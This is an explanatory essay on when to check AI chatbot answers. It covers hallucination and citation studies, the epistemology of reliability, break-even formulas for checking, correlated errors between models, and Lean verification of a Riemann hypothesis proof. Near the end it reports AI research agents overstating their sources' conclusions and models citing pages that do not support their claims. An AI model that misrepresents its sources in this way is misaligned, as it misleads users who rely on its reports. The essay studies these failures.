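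Some false statements have little to do with reasoning. Many research papers are available mainly as PDF files, and the models couldn't open PDFs from the links in their search results. They could find a paper's title and summary but had to guess the details. A model that reasoned better could have said that it hadn't read the paper, but it could have described the contents correctly only by luck.

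Depending on the model, between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first reply also turned up again later in the conversation. Sinha and colleagues found something similar when they put wrong totals into a model's record of its earlier sums.

These rates have limitations. The judging model agreed with two human annotators on 88% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, but the comparison covered only about 120 claims, all from research questions. True claims also count as hallucinations if the cited source doesn't contain them. The questions were deliberately hard, and the models date from late 2025. Still, judging errors on one claim in eight can't account for a fall from 84% to 30%, or for the gap between missing sources and unsupported claims.

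If the tenant uploads her contract, the chatbot no longer has to find the information. The FACTS tests from Google DeepMind (2025) measure this situation separately, in a test called Grounding that checks whether answers stick to a supplied document. The other three tests cover search, recall and questions about images. The best of 15 models, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 68.8% overall. That score combines all four tests, and the models generally did worst on images, so it doesn't show how often they make errors about documents.

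Artificial Analysis also runs a stricter test in which models produce legal work from a set of source documents. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. This seems the right standard for a contract summary, where one invented clause can do more harm than several omissions.

### Whether reasoning models hallucinate less

OpenAI's April 2025 system card for its new reasoning models o3 and o4-mini reported hallucination rates of 33% and 48% on questions about public figures, compared with 16% for the older o1. These rates suggested that reasoning might make the problem worse, but o3 also answered more questions correctly than o1, 59% against 47%. OpenAI explained that o3 made more claims overall, and so more right ones and more wrong ones. The smaller o4-mini did worse than o1 on both measures, probably because it had less knowledge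 to draw on.

GPT-5.5 repeated the pattern a year later. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* reports that it had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience at the time, 57%, but a hallucination rate of about 86%. The rate was 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These rates and the models' overall scores imply that about 39% of GPT-5.5's answers were wrong, compared with about 30% of Claude's and 29% of Gemini's. GPT-5.5 was the least reliable of the three by both measures, but the gap in wrong answers, which is what a user would have noticed, was much smaller than the gap in hallucination rates.

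Longer answers also give a model more chances to make a mistake. According to OpenAI figures summarised in a newsletter by karozieminski, GPT-5.5's individual claims were right about 23% more often than its predecessor's, but the chance of a mistake somewhere in a reply fell by only 3% because the replies contained more claims. Suppose a model makes 10 claims and gets each one wrong 3% of the time. It has a 26% chance of at least one error. A successor that is wrong only 2.3% of the time but makes 13 claims has the same chance.

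Fan and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning by changing the reasoning setting within the same model, since different models also differ in many other ways. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 had a hallucination rate of 46.4% with reasoning off and 25.7% at the highest setting, though the medium setting did worse than the low one. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting, and DeepSeek's reasoning version did no better than its ordinary one. At higher settings the models also cited more sources, which added more claims that could be wrong.

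The results for declining to answer are just as mixed. When they reasoned first, GPT-5.2 declined more questions about obscure facts, while the DeepSeek models tended to decline fewer. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (2026) describes a test called BullshitBench, which asks models nonsensical questions. GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more computing power for its reasoning, accepted more of these questions than the standard version did. Peter Gostev, who published the results, thinks that reasoning models often use the extra reasoning to justify the question instead of objecting to it. He suspects that the later stages of training make more difference.

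The latest figures from Artificial Analysis fit that view. Although all three models ran at high effort settings, their hallucination rates on the same questions were 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and about 69% for Claude Fable 5.1. A chain of thought gives a model a chance to detect that it lacks the answer. Whether its response then reflects this seems to depend largely on how its developers trained it to handle uncertainty.

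## Whether the answer decides the need to check

Even if somebody proved that the chatbot reasons, or that it doesn't, the tenant would still have to decide whether to spend an evening checking its answer against the statute. Inferences A and B imply that such a proof would settle the decision, because the second premise of each links the kind of process behind an answer to how far people can trust it. These premises are easier to test than claims about language models, since they cover everything that reasons and everything that doesn't.

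### Trust without reasoning, and reasoning without trust

People rely on pocket calculators for their tax returns, even though a calculator doesn't reason in any demanding sense. They also know roughly when it stops being accurate, such as when a number has more digits than the display. This is a counterexample to the assumption behind Inference A, that people can't trust something that only follows rules or patterns.

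AlphaFold is a closer comparison because it is a trained neural network whose method nobody fully understands. This Google DeepMind program predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that it makes "some kind of incredibly complex statistical associations" that seem to work. According to *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, biologists widely adopted such programs largely because of extensive testing. The tests included controlled trials in which the programs had to make their predictions in advance.

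Testing has also shown where AlphaFold goes wrong. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* calls AlphaFold's predictions "often astonishingly accurate", but reports that even those with very high confidence scores differed from experimental structures about twice as much as experimental structures from different crystal forms differed from each other. Proteins that switch between two shapes are much harder to predict. *AlphaFold3*, a review of the newer version, describes a test in which more than 280,000 predictions for 92 such proteins captured only seven of the switched shapes.

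A defender of inference A could point out that people tested these tools thoroughly before relying on them. But testing a tool on a sample of problems is different from checking each answer it gives. The conclusion of inference A is that a person must check every output by hand, which nobody does with a calculator.

Inference B assumes that people can trust anything that reasons. Human examiners reason, but *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) collects a century of evidence that they disagree with each other. In 1912 and 1913, teachers gave identical exam papers marks that differed by dozens of points. In a British clinical exam for doctors, the examiner's strictness changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail results. When 28 graders in computing education used the same marking scheme, their marks hardly agreed, and individual graders were inconsistent when they marked the same work again.

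Experts also make mistakes when they write answers. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions for testing AI. In 16 cases, the official answer was incorrect or physically impossible.

Even flawless reasoning can give a false conclusion if it starts from a false premise. If a tenancy ended on 1 June and the limit is 30 days, it follows that the landlord's deadline was 1 July. But if the statute allows only 14 days, the deadline was 15 June.

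All four combinations of reasoning and reliability therefore occur:

| | Reliable at the task | Unreliable at the task |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | An experienced bookkeeper checking a small shop's accounts | The 28 graders marking the same work |
| Doesn't reason in a demanding sense | A pocket calculator adding prices | AlphaFold 3 predicting the second shape of a protein that switches |

AlphaFold belongs in the left column for many ordinary proteins. A language model's column also depends on the task, whether or not the model reasons. To decide whether to check an answer, the tenant needs to know how reliable the chatbot is on questions like hers.

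### Reliability as a reason to believe

Reliabilism is the philosophical view that reliability is what justifies a belief. Alvin Goldman proposed its best-known version in 1979. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) explains that he considered a belief justified if the process that caused it tends to produce true beliefs. Perception and good memory usually qualify, while wishful thinking and guesswork don't. The person doesn't need to know how the process works. Goldman set no exact threshold, but the process must produce true beliefs well over half the time.

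He treated inference separately. An inference is conditionally reliable if it usually leads to true conclusions when its premises are true, and its conclusion is justified only if its premises are also justified. Inference B leaves out the condition that the premises be justified.

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) applies reliabilism to algorithms, arguing that a person is justified in believing a reliable algorithm's output even if nobody can trace how the algorithm produced it. Evidence of reliability can come from technical tests, the scientific methods behind the algorithm, and experts who have examined its results. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) adds that reliability gives people "defeasible" reasons to act on an output, which further evidence can overturn.

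Durán doesn't think a high test score is enough to justify believing a model's output. In 2016 two computer scientists trained a network on about 1,850 identity photos to separate criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Durán argues that this score didn't justify believing that a particular person was a criminal, because facial traits alone don't support that conclusion. He also doubts the score would be as high on a larger and more varied set of photos.

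Critics of reliabilism describe a man called Norman who has perfectly reliable clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York. The belief is true, yet most people feel he isn't justified in holding it. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) defends the rival view, internalism, which requires people to have access to the reasons that support their beliefs. If the tenant uses a reliable chatbot without knowing anything about its record, she is in Norman's position. Test results would help her on either view, because they are evidence of reliability that she can consult.

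But she can't create that evidence by trusting the chatbot. In another example, a driver called Roxanne believes whatever her fuel gauge shows. Each time it shows "full", she concludes that the tank is full and that the gauge was right again, and eventually she decides that it is reliable. She has tested nothing, because her method could never show that the gauge was wrong. Someone who has never checked a chatbot's answers but says it has been right a hundred times has made the same mistake.

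The hardest objection to using an error rate is the generality problem, which is that the process behind a belief can be described in several ways, each with a different error rate. When someone sees a maple tree on a sunny afternoon, the process could be described as perception, as vision, or as seeing a nearby tree in good light. The tenant's question can likewise be classed as a question about law, about deposits, or about a lodger's deposit. A chatbot might be wrong on 10% of legal questions, 3% of deposit questions and 40% of questions about lodgers' deposits.

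One solution, proposed by the philosopher Jack Lyons, is to group beliefs by the algorithm that produced them and the conditions that affect it, such as lighting. If a chatbot handles ordinary deposit questions and lodgers' questions differently, one error rate won't cover both. On this approach, the mechanism matters even to a reliabilist, because it determines which questions should be grouped together.

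### Where the mechanism still matters

Mitchell's demand for "the right answer for the right reason" makes most sense for questions the model hasn't been tested on. Yeadon and colleagues had three leading models write 237 solutions to physics problems. Of the 154 with a correct final answer, 24 contained an error in the reasoning. Those errors didn't matter to someone who needed only those answers, but an error that cancels out in one problem may not do so when the numbers change.

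A calculator uses the same procedure for every sum, so a few thousand tests are good evidence about sums that nobody has tried. Tests of a system that depends on familiar examples don't give the same assurance about unfamiliar ones. *AlphaInterp*, a study of AlphaFold 3's inner workings, makes this argument about the many tools that scientists have built on AlphaFold. Those tools have a sound basis if AlphaFold has learned the physics that connects a protein's sequence to its shape, but they may fail on unfamiliar proteins if it mainly matches training examples. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* gives some reason for concern, since its title refers to predicted shapes that stayed the same when, physically, they should have changed.

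Average scores are a poor guide to how a model will do on new questions. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) note that DeepSeek-R1's score of 79.8% on a maths competition is of little use for predicting whether it will solve any one problem, or how it will do on other maths tests. Their method, ADeLe, rates each task from 0 to 5 on how much it demands of 18 abilities, including logical reasoning, knowledge of various fields and coping with unusual material. A model's score for an ability is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Comparing the model's scores with a new task's ratings gives a prediction of whether the model will succeed.

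Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports about 88% accuracy in predicting whether models such as GPT-4o would succeed at a task. That figure is hard to judge alone, because if a model gets 80% of tasks right, always predicting success will be right 80% of the time. But ADeLe did better than other prediction methods, particularly on unfamiliar tasks, and needed no information about how the models worked inside.

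Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) says the study resolves the debate about AI reasoning, because tests that seemed to conflict had demanded different levels of the same abilities. The same model can score above 90% on an easier reasoning test and below 15% on a harder one. This difference in demands explains much of the disagreement about scores, but the method doesn't examine the process that produces them, so it can't settle what kind of process it is.

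How hard people find a question is only a partial guide to whether a model will fail on it, though it would be a better guide if models reasoned as people do. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on puzzles that more people solved, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles for which every human answer was wrong. Conversely, *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models missed the word "loll" 98% of the time in puzzles where 83% of people found it.

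Asking the model how hard a question is doesn't help much either. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated the difficulty of tasks from a graduate economics exam without solving them. Their ratings identified the very hardest tasks but were otherwise barely related to how often the models succeeded. So if a question seems easy to the tenant and the chatbot rates it as easy, that is only weak evidence that the answer is right.

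The mechanism could also affect whether two models make the same mistake. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 would mean no connection. The researchers convert such a correlation, ρ, into an effective number of independent judges:

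effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

For three judges and a correlation of 0.56, the result is 1.4. These figures also imply that when one model is wrong, a second has about a 60% chance of being wrong too, compared with about 8% if their errors were independent. The correlation hardly changed when the researchers allowed for how difficult each item was for a group of smaller models.

Smaller models with downloadable weights shared far fewer errors with the leading models but were also much less accurate. Adding five of them to six leading models raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90% to 91.5%, but the three best models alone reached 93.3%.

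Models seem to share mistakes more often on unfamiliar questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compared forecasts from six models and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.42 for events before their training data ended and 0.62 for later events. Some correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes every cautious forecaster wrong. But *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.77 among three older models and cites 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

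Asking one model the same question repeatedly has a similar weakness. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed answers that GPT-4.1, an older model, had given to hard science questions, each asked 50 times. When at least 80% of its answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

Bubeck responds to worries about how the models work by saying that results are what count. "We're trying to build these models so that they can solve problems that matter," he told Quanta. His reply works when someone can check the result directly. Once Lean had accepted the proof of VP ≠ VNP, how the model found it made no difference to whether it was correct. The reply is weaker for the tenant, who has no proof checker. She can judge her answer only from how the chatbot does on other questions, so she needs some reason to think those questions resemble hers.

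That reason doesn't have to come from inside the model. Hossain and colleagues measured shared errors without knowing what caused them, and ADeLe's predictions came from the models' answers. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta that he wants a system to "apply an algorithm reliably, regardless of whether you call [it] reasoning or not". Knowing the mechanism would be most useful for questions that nobody has tested.

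### When a check is worth its cost

Checking pays when the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost:

p × d × L > C

Here p is the probability that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that the check finds the error if there is one, L is the loss that finding it would avert, and C is the cost of the check. Dividing by d × L gives the break-even error rate:

p* = C / (d × L)

If the answer is more likely than this to be wrong, checking pays.

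Factories have used a simpler version for decades. Michel Baudin's blog (2017) describes a rule from W. Edwards Deming, an expert on industrial quality. Under this rule, inspecting every part is worthwhile only if the share of defective parts is higher than the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a defective one. Deming's rule has no d, so it treats inspection as perfect. *Inspecting Supplier Material*, from SPC for Excel, says the rule also assumes that the factory tests the finished product before it leaves, so a bad part costs only a repair. A wrong legal answer may go into a letter or a court claim without any such test.

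The table below uses invented figures to illustrate the sums. In the first case, the tenant will lose £2,000 if she sues on the basis of a wrong rule, and checking takes three hours, which she values at £60. In the second, she asks the chatbot which day the council collects recycling. A wrong answer means a full bin for another fortnight, a nuisance she values at £2, and checking the council's website takes 90 seconds.

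| | Deposit claim | Recycling day |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an error (p) | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that the check finds it (d) | 80% | 95% |
| Loss averted (L) | £2,000 | £2 |
| Cost of checking (C) | £60 | £0.50 |
| Expected saving (p × d × L) | £160 | £0.19 |
| Break-even error rate (p*) | 3.75% | 26% |

She should check the deposit answer but not the recycling day, although the chatbot is equally likely to be wrong about both. Whether the chatbot reasons can matter only by changing one of the quantities in the formula, mainly p.

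Shared mistakes reduce d when the check is to ask another model. Suppose she asks a second chatbot the deposit question. This chatbot is wrong 8% of the time, and it agrees with the first. If their errors were independent, the chance that the answer is wrong would fall from 10% to about 1%, and she could skip the evening's work. If the second chatbot repeats 60% of the first one's mistakes, as the judging experiment suggests, the chance falls only to about 6%, which is still above her break-even rate of 3.75%, so she should look up the statute.

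A check may also fail because the person doing it lacks the relevant knowledge. *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, an essay Stein wrote with the help of several AI tools, describes an office worker who asks an AI whether a contract clause is enforceable. Someone who doesn't know what a sound legal answer looks like can't tell a good one from a subtly flawed one. For that person d is close to zero, so rereading the answer isn't worth even a few minutes. The answer could still be wrong, so if the stakes are high, it makes sense to ask or pay someone who can spot an error.

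### When nobody knows the error rate

The tenant is unlikely to find a measured error rate for questions about lodgers' deposits where she lives, but she only needs to judge whether the rate is above or below 3.75%. If she thinks it could be anywhere from 5% to 40%, she should check, and knowing the exact figure wouldn't change that.

If her estimates fall on both sides of the break-even rate, she can use their average. If she thinks the error rate is equally likely to be 1% or 20%, the average is 10.5%, so checking is worthwhile despite a 50% chance that the chatbot is very reliable on this topic. For the recycling question, this uncertainty doesn't matter because both rates are below the break-even rate of 26%.

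A record of correct answers would have to be fairly long to justify skipping the check. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3.75%, someone would need about 79 checked answers to similar questions, all of them correct, because a model with a 3.75% error rate would still have about a 5% chance of getting 79 right in a row. A developer or a law firm could collect that many, but a tenant with one dispute can't. The record may also go out of date, since developers keep changing their models.

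Under Baudin's rule for parts from suppliers, a factory accepts shipments without inspection when it trusts the supplier and the part is established. When either is new, it inspects everything until the results improve. People can treat a new kind of question the same way. If many similar questions will follow, early checks are worth more than the formula implies, because they also provide evidence about the error rate.

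### When a sample is enough

A company with thousands of similar outputs can estimate the error rate by checking some of them. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model sorts 10,000 customer emails by department. Checking an email costs £0.50 and finds any error, and a misdirected email costs £5, so the break-even error rate is 10%. Staff check 200 emails chosen at random and find six mistakes. The error rate is probably between 1% and 6%, with 3% as the best estimate. Checking the other 9,800 emails would cost £4,900 and prevent about £1,470 in losses, so the company should not check them.

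The company can learn from the sample whether checking every email would be worthwhile, but sampling leaves nearly 300 emails in the wrong place. Deming similarly objected to sampling in factories because it guarantees that some customers will receive defective products. Sampling is enough only when the company can tolerate the remaining errors or correct them later.

A random sample may also include too few rare cases to measure how often they are handled wrongly. If 50 of the 10,000 emails report a gas leak, a random sample of 200 will contain one of them on average. The company can then infer almost nothing about the error rate on those emails from the overall rate of 3%, and a mistake with one of them could cost far more than £5. The company should have someone read every email that might report a gas leak.

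Organisations can also check answers only when someone complains. *Explain Your Code* (2026) describes an AI system that examined 247 students on their programming work in 546 sittings. No person reviewed a grade before it was recorded, but students could appeal to teaching assistants, who then read the transcript and the code. Human examiners would have needed about 146 hours for the sittings alone, while running the system took a teaching assistant about 40 hours over the semester. Students filed 23 appeals, 13 of which came from one recurring error that the staff corrected for every affected student.

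The appeals don't give the system's error rate, because students whose grades were too high had no reason to appeal. Regrading a random sample of the sittings could have revealed those mistakes too.

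## Ways of checking and what each can catch

How likely a check is to find an error depends largely on how independent the check is of the answer. A check is independent to the extent that whatever caused the error wouldn't also cause the check to miss it. If a chatbot invents a court decision and the user asks it whether the decision is real, the lack of information that led to the invention may also lead it to answer yes. Searching the court's own database avoids this problem because the results don't depend on the chatbot.

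Checks also differ in how much work they take. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 × 97 = 8,051. A completed sudoku and a quotation with a page number are similarly easy to check, because the reader knows where to look. A claim that something doesn't exist is much harder to check. If the chatbot says that no exception applies to the tenant, she has to go through the exceptions herself, which is most of the work she wanted to avoid.

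### Rereading and asking again

Rereading is the easiest check and the least independent. It can reveal a contradiction, an impossible date or a step that doesn't follow, but it usually won't reveal a false statement that has the same form as a correct one.

The wording of a reference gives some clues to whether it is real. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, trained a program to separate real references from doubtful ones by their wording alone. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 58% for calling every reference real. But it relied on details such as the length of the author list, which few readers would think to check.

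The references came from ten models without search tools. Naser asked them for important papers on about 100 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, and repeated each request three times. This produced 69,557 citations, which Naser looked up in three scholarly databases. Depending on the model, between 11.4% and 56.8% had no close match. Titles that came up more than once did much better:

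| Where the title appeared | Share found in the databases |
|---|---|
| In one model's answers only | 16.5% |
| In two models' answers | 87.4% |
| In three or more models' answers | 95.6% |
| In one of a model's three attempts | 28.6% |
| In two or three of a model's attempts | 88.9% |

A model that has learned a real title tends to repeat it, while made-up titles rarely match because there are thousands of plausible ones. Agreement is weaker evidence when there are few plausible wrong answers. For example, two chatbots guessing whether the landlord may keep the deposit would agree half the time by chance. Ding found that GPT-4.1 was often wrong on hard science questions even when it almost always gave the same answer.

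The rise from 16.5% to 95.6% also overstates how much agreement helps. The lower figure covers only titles that no other model gave, while 58% of all the citations had a match. Many of the unmatched citations were real papers with garbled details. More than half closely resembled a real work, and a model with web search classified 71 of 75 such near matches as genuine. Since two models are unlikely to garble a title in the same way, agreement partly selects for titles that the models reproduced accurately.

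Agreement between models can still mislead, because several models can learn the same mistake from the same web pages. Related models are especially likely to agree, so checking an answer with a second model from the same family is less useful. On a scale where 1 means identical lists of titles, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano scored 0.54, while most pairs scored between 0.15 and 0.25.

Agreement also favours famous works. The typical real paper the models named had hundreds of citations, compared with 50 to 100 for a typical paper in these fields. A minor court decision could be real and still appear in only one chatbot's answer, so the tenant shouldn't reject it for that reason. Naser left out the largest models and those specialised for reasoning, so the percentages may differ for them. In this audit, "accuracy" means only that the cited work exists.

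### Three questions about a citation

Someone checking a citation needs to know whether the work exists, whether it says what the answer claims, and whether it is right.

Software can mostly check whether a linked web page ever existed. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, collected 53,090 links from ten models and tried to open them. When a link failed, they looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages. Depending on the model, 5% to 18% of links failed, and 3% to 13% also had no archived copy, so those pages had probably never existed. The archive is incomplete, so they may have counted some real pages as invented.

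Rao and colleagues then gave three models an 83-line program that ran this check, so that the models could replace bad links before answering. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, and to below 1% for the other two. The program couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because websites block automated visits. A smaller model also ran the program but kept proposing links that the program had flagged.

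A working link says little about whether the page supports the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models search the web and write reports with references. They tested each link, then had an AI judge compare the page with the sentence that cited it. These are four of the models:

| Model | Link works | Page is on the topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
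| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

More searching made the problem worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages.

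The scoring may be too harsh. The researchers applied a reference at the end of a passage to every earlier sentence in it that had no reference of its own, though the reference may have been for only some of them. The judge also counted uncertain cases as failures. But Fan and colleagues found the same pattern with a different method, and *DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit of AI search tools, reports citation accuracy of 40% to 80%. To catch these errors, someone has to open the source and look for the supporting passage, which usually takes a few minutes for one important claim.

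A source can match the chatbot's claim exactly and still be wrong. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2026) tested four assistants on 100 claims about subjects that attract misinformation, and found that GPT-4o cited more unreliable sources when the subject was sensitive. The tenant might find the chatbot's rule on a letting agent's page without realising that the law has changed since the agent wrote it. A second website helps only if it didn't copy the first. The current statute is a better check because its words determine the rule, although she may need a court decision to interpret them. Medical questions have no text with that kind of authority.

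### Recalculating and running tests

A calculator is an independent check on a language model's arithmetic, because nothing that leads the model to a wrong total would affect the calculator. Recalculating catches arithmetic errors but not wrong inputs. If the chatbot left one of the tenant's rent payments out of its list and she adds up that list, she will confirm the wrong total. To catch the missing payment, she needs to work from her bank statements.

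Running a program shows whether it works on the inputs tested. A program that calculates deposit deadlines could pass every test with dates in 2026 and then fail in 2028, when a period includes 29 February. The correct answers used in the tests also need to come from a separate source. If the same model writes both the program and the tests, and wrongly counts the day the tenancy ends as day one in both, the program will pass.

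A proof can cover every possible input. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 translate parts of CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The work led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that could crash the program or corrupt its memory. Python has been in use since 1991, but the bugs were in cases that seldom come up, such as when a number exceeds the code's limit by one. To prove something about a function, the model had to specify what the function does in those cases too.

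The proofs are about the Lean copies, though. Andrews and Zhang compared each copy with the original program on tens of thousands of inputs, so the claim that the two match still depends on testing.

### A proof that nobody had to read

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the "non-trivial" zeros of a certain function that encodes the prime numbers lie on a single line. If true, it gives the best possible bound on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. The release consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, without a paper. Alpöge said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis,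 checked in Lean*.

A person reading one line per second, eight hours a day, would need more than a year and a half to read the code, but nobody had to. A Lean file states a theorem and then gives a proof in steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. A fairly small program, the kernel, checks every step and rejects the proof if one fails. As with VP ≠ VNP, people could accept the result without deciding whether the model reasons.

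The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its library of mathematics, Mathlib, certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct.
2. The code compiles, as dozens of people had confirmed.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement.
4. Several independent checkers accept the proof.

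Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that nanoda, a checker with its own code, accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that this version proves the same five theorems, including a more general form of the hypothesis, and that six kernels accepted it.

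Rubinstein is also writing a guide that mathematicians can read. The 265-page draft of 22 November still depends on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. Mathematicians therefore know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but most can't yet explain why. That is enough to use the result, but not to learn from the proof.

### What people still had to check

Lean doesn't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a short piece of code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement in the code is false. Lean accepts it as a statement, though no valid proof of it exists.

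A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous, because the proof then succeeds and seems to establish more than it does. Lean code that comes with a paper can mislead readers in a similar way. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Buzzard reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper had Lean code could easily assume so.

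The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had published a formal statement of it for Mathlib the year before, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit Alpöge's proof. Experts had examined the Mathlib statement, and two programs confirmed that his theorem matched it. Other statements are much harder to examine. The classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom proved in Lean in October, has a formal statement that depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases.

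People also had to consider whether the kernel itself was sound. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Lean's kernel and nanoda both accepted the disproof. De Moura (2026), who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the two programs had different bugs. Lean's kernel failed to examine one expression, and a week-old version of nanoda examined it but missed what was wrong with it. De Moura and his colleagues had a fix ready an hour after someone reported the bug.

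Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) compares a second checker to a spare car that you tow behind your own and that turns out to have broken down too. Its author knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that a search with an OpenAI system had found several more bugs in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. A second checker evidently helps, but less against someone who can study both programs and design a proof to fool them.

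Lean's developers have since added checkers that come with proofs of their own. One of them, con-leche, has a proof that it can't accept a false theorem, provided standard set theory is consistent. de Moura notes that the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could still contain a bug, so the developers made a second version, con-ron, in another programming language. Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, which makes the argument slightly circular. Still, an error in the Riemann proof would have had to get past all of these programs. Breitner, the developer who supervised con-leche, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he hasn't seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to.

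Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician, raises a more general doubt in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" because he hasn't studied the proofs himself. He has a point, since most people who accept the Riemann proof haven't run any checks themselves. But this authority is unusually easy to challenge, because Rubinstein published the scripts for his checks. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can repeat them, and a rejection by even one kernel would be newsworthy.

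A written proof can also be faulty even if the theorem is true and has a valid Lean proof. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue that the Lean proof accompanying an OpenAI result on fluid flow doesn't match the written one.

### Summaries, forecasts and advice

Lean can check a proof because the theorem statement specifies exactly what the proof has to establish. Nobody can specify a good summary that exactly. A tenant can compare each sentence of a contract summary with the contract, but to find out whether the summary omits an important clause, she has to read the whole contract. Searching the contract for "deposit" would help, but she would miss a clause that used another word.

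A summary can also overstate its sources without inventing anything. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, examined the main conclusions of AI-written research reports. For each conclusion, one AI agent searched the cited sources for support and another searched them for evidence against it. A model then rated how far the conclusion went beyond the evidence. In one example, a report favoured one way of generating images over another. One of its cited sources had found that people preferred its system's pictures, but that the system scored lower on a standard test.

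By this measure, about a quarter of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions were materially overstated, compared with 45% to 54% of Claude Opus 5.5's and 85% to 93% of Gemini Deep Research's. The exact rates depend on an AI's judgement of how cautious a conclusion should be. Someone who opened one source and found a supporting sentence would have missed the problem, because the contrary evidence may be elsewhere in the same paper or in another source.

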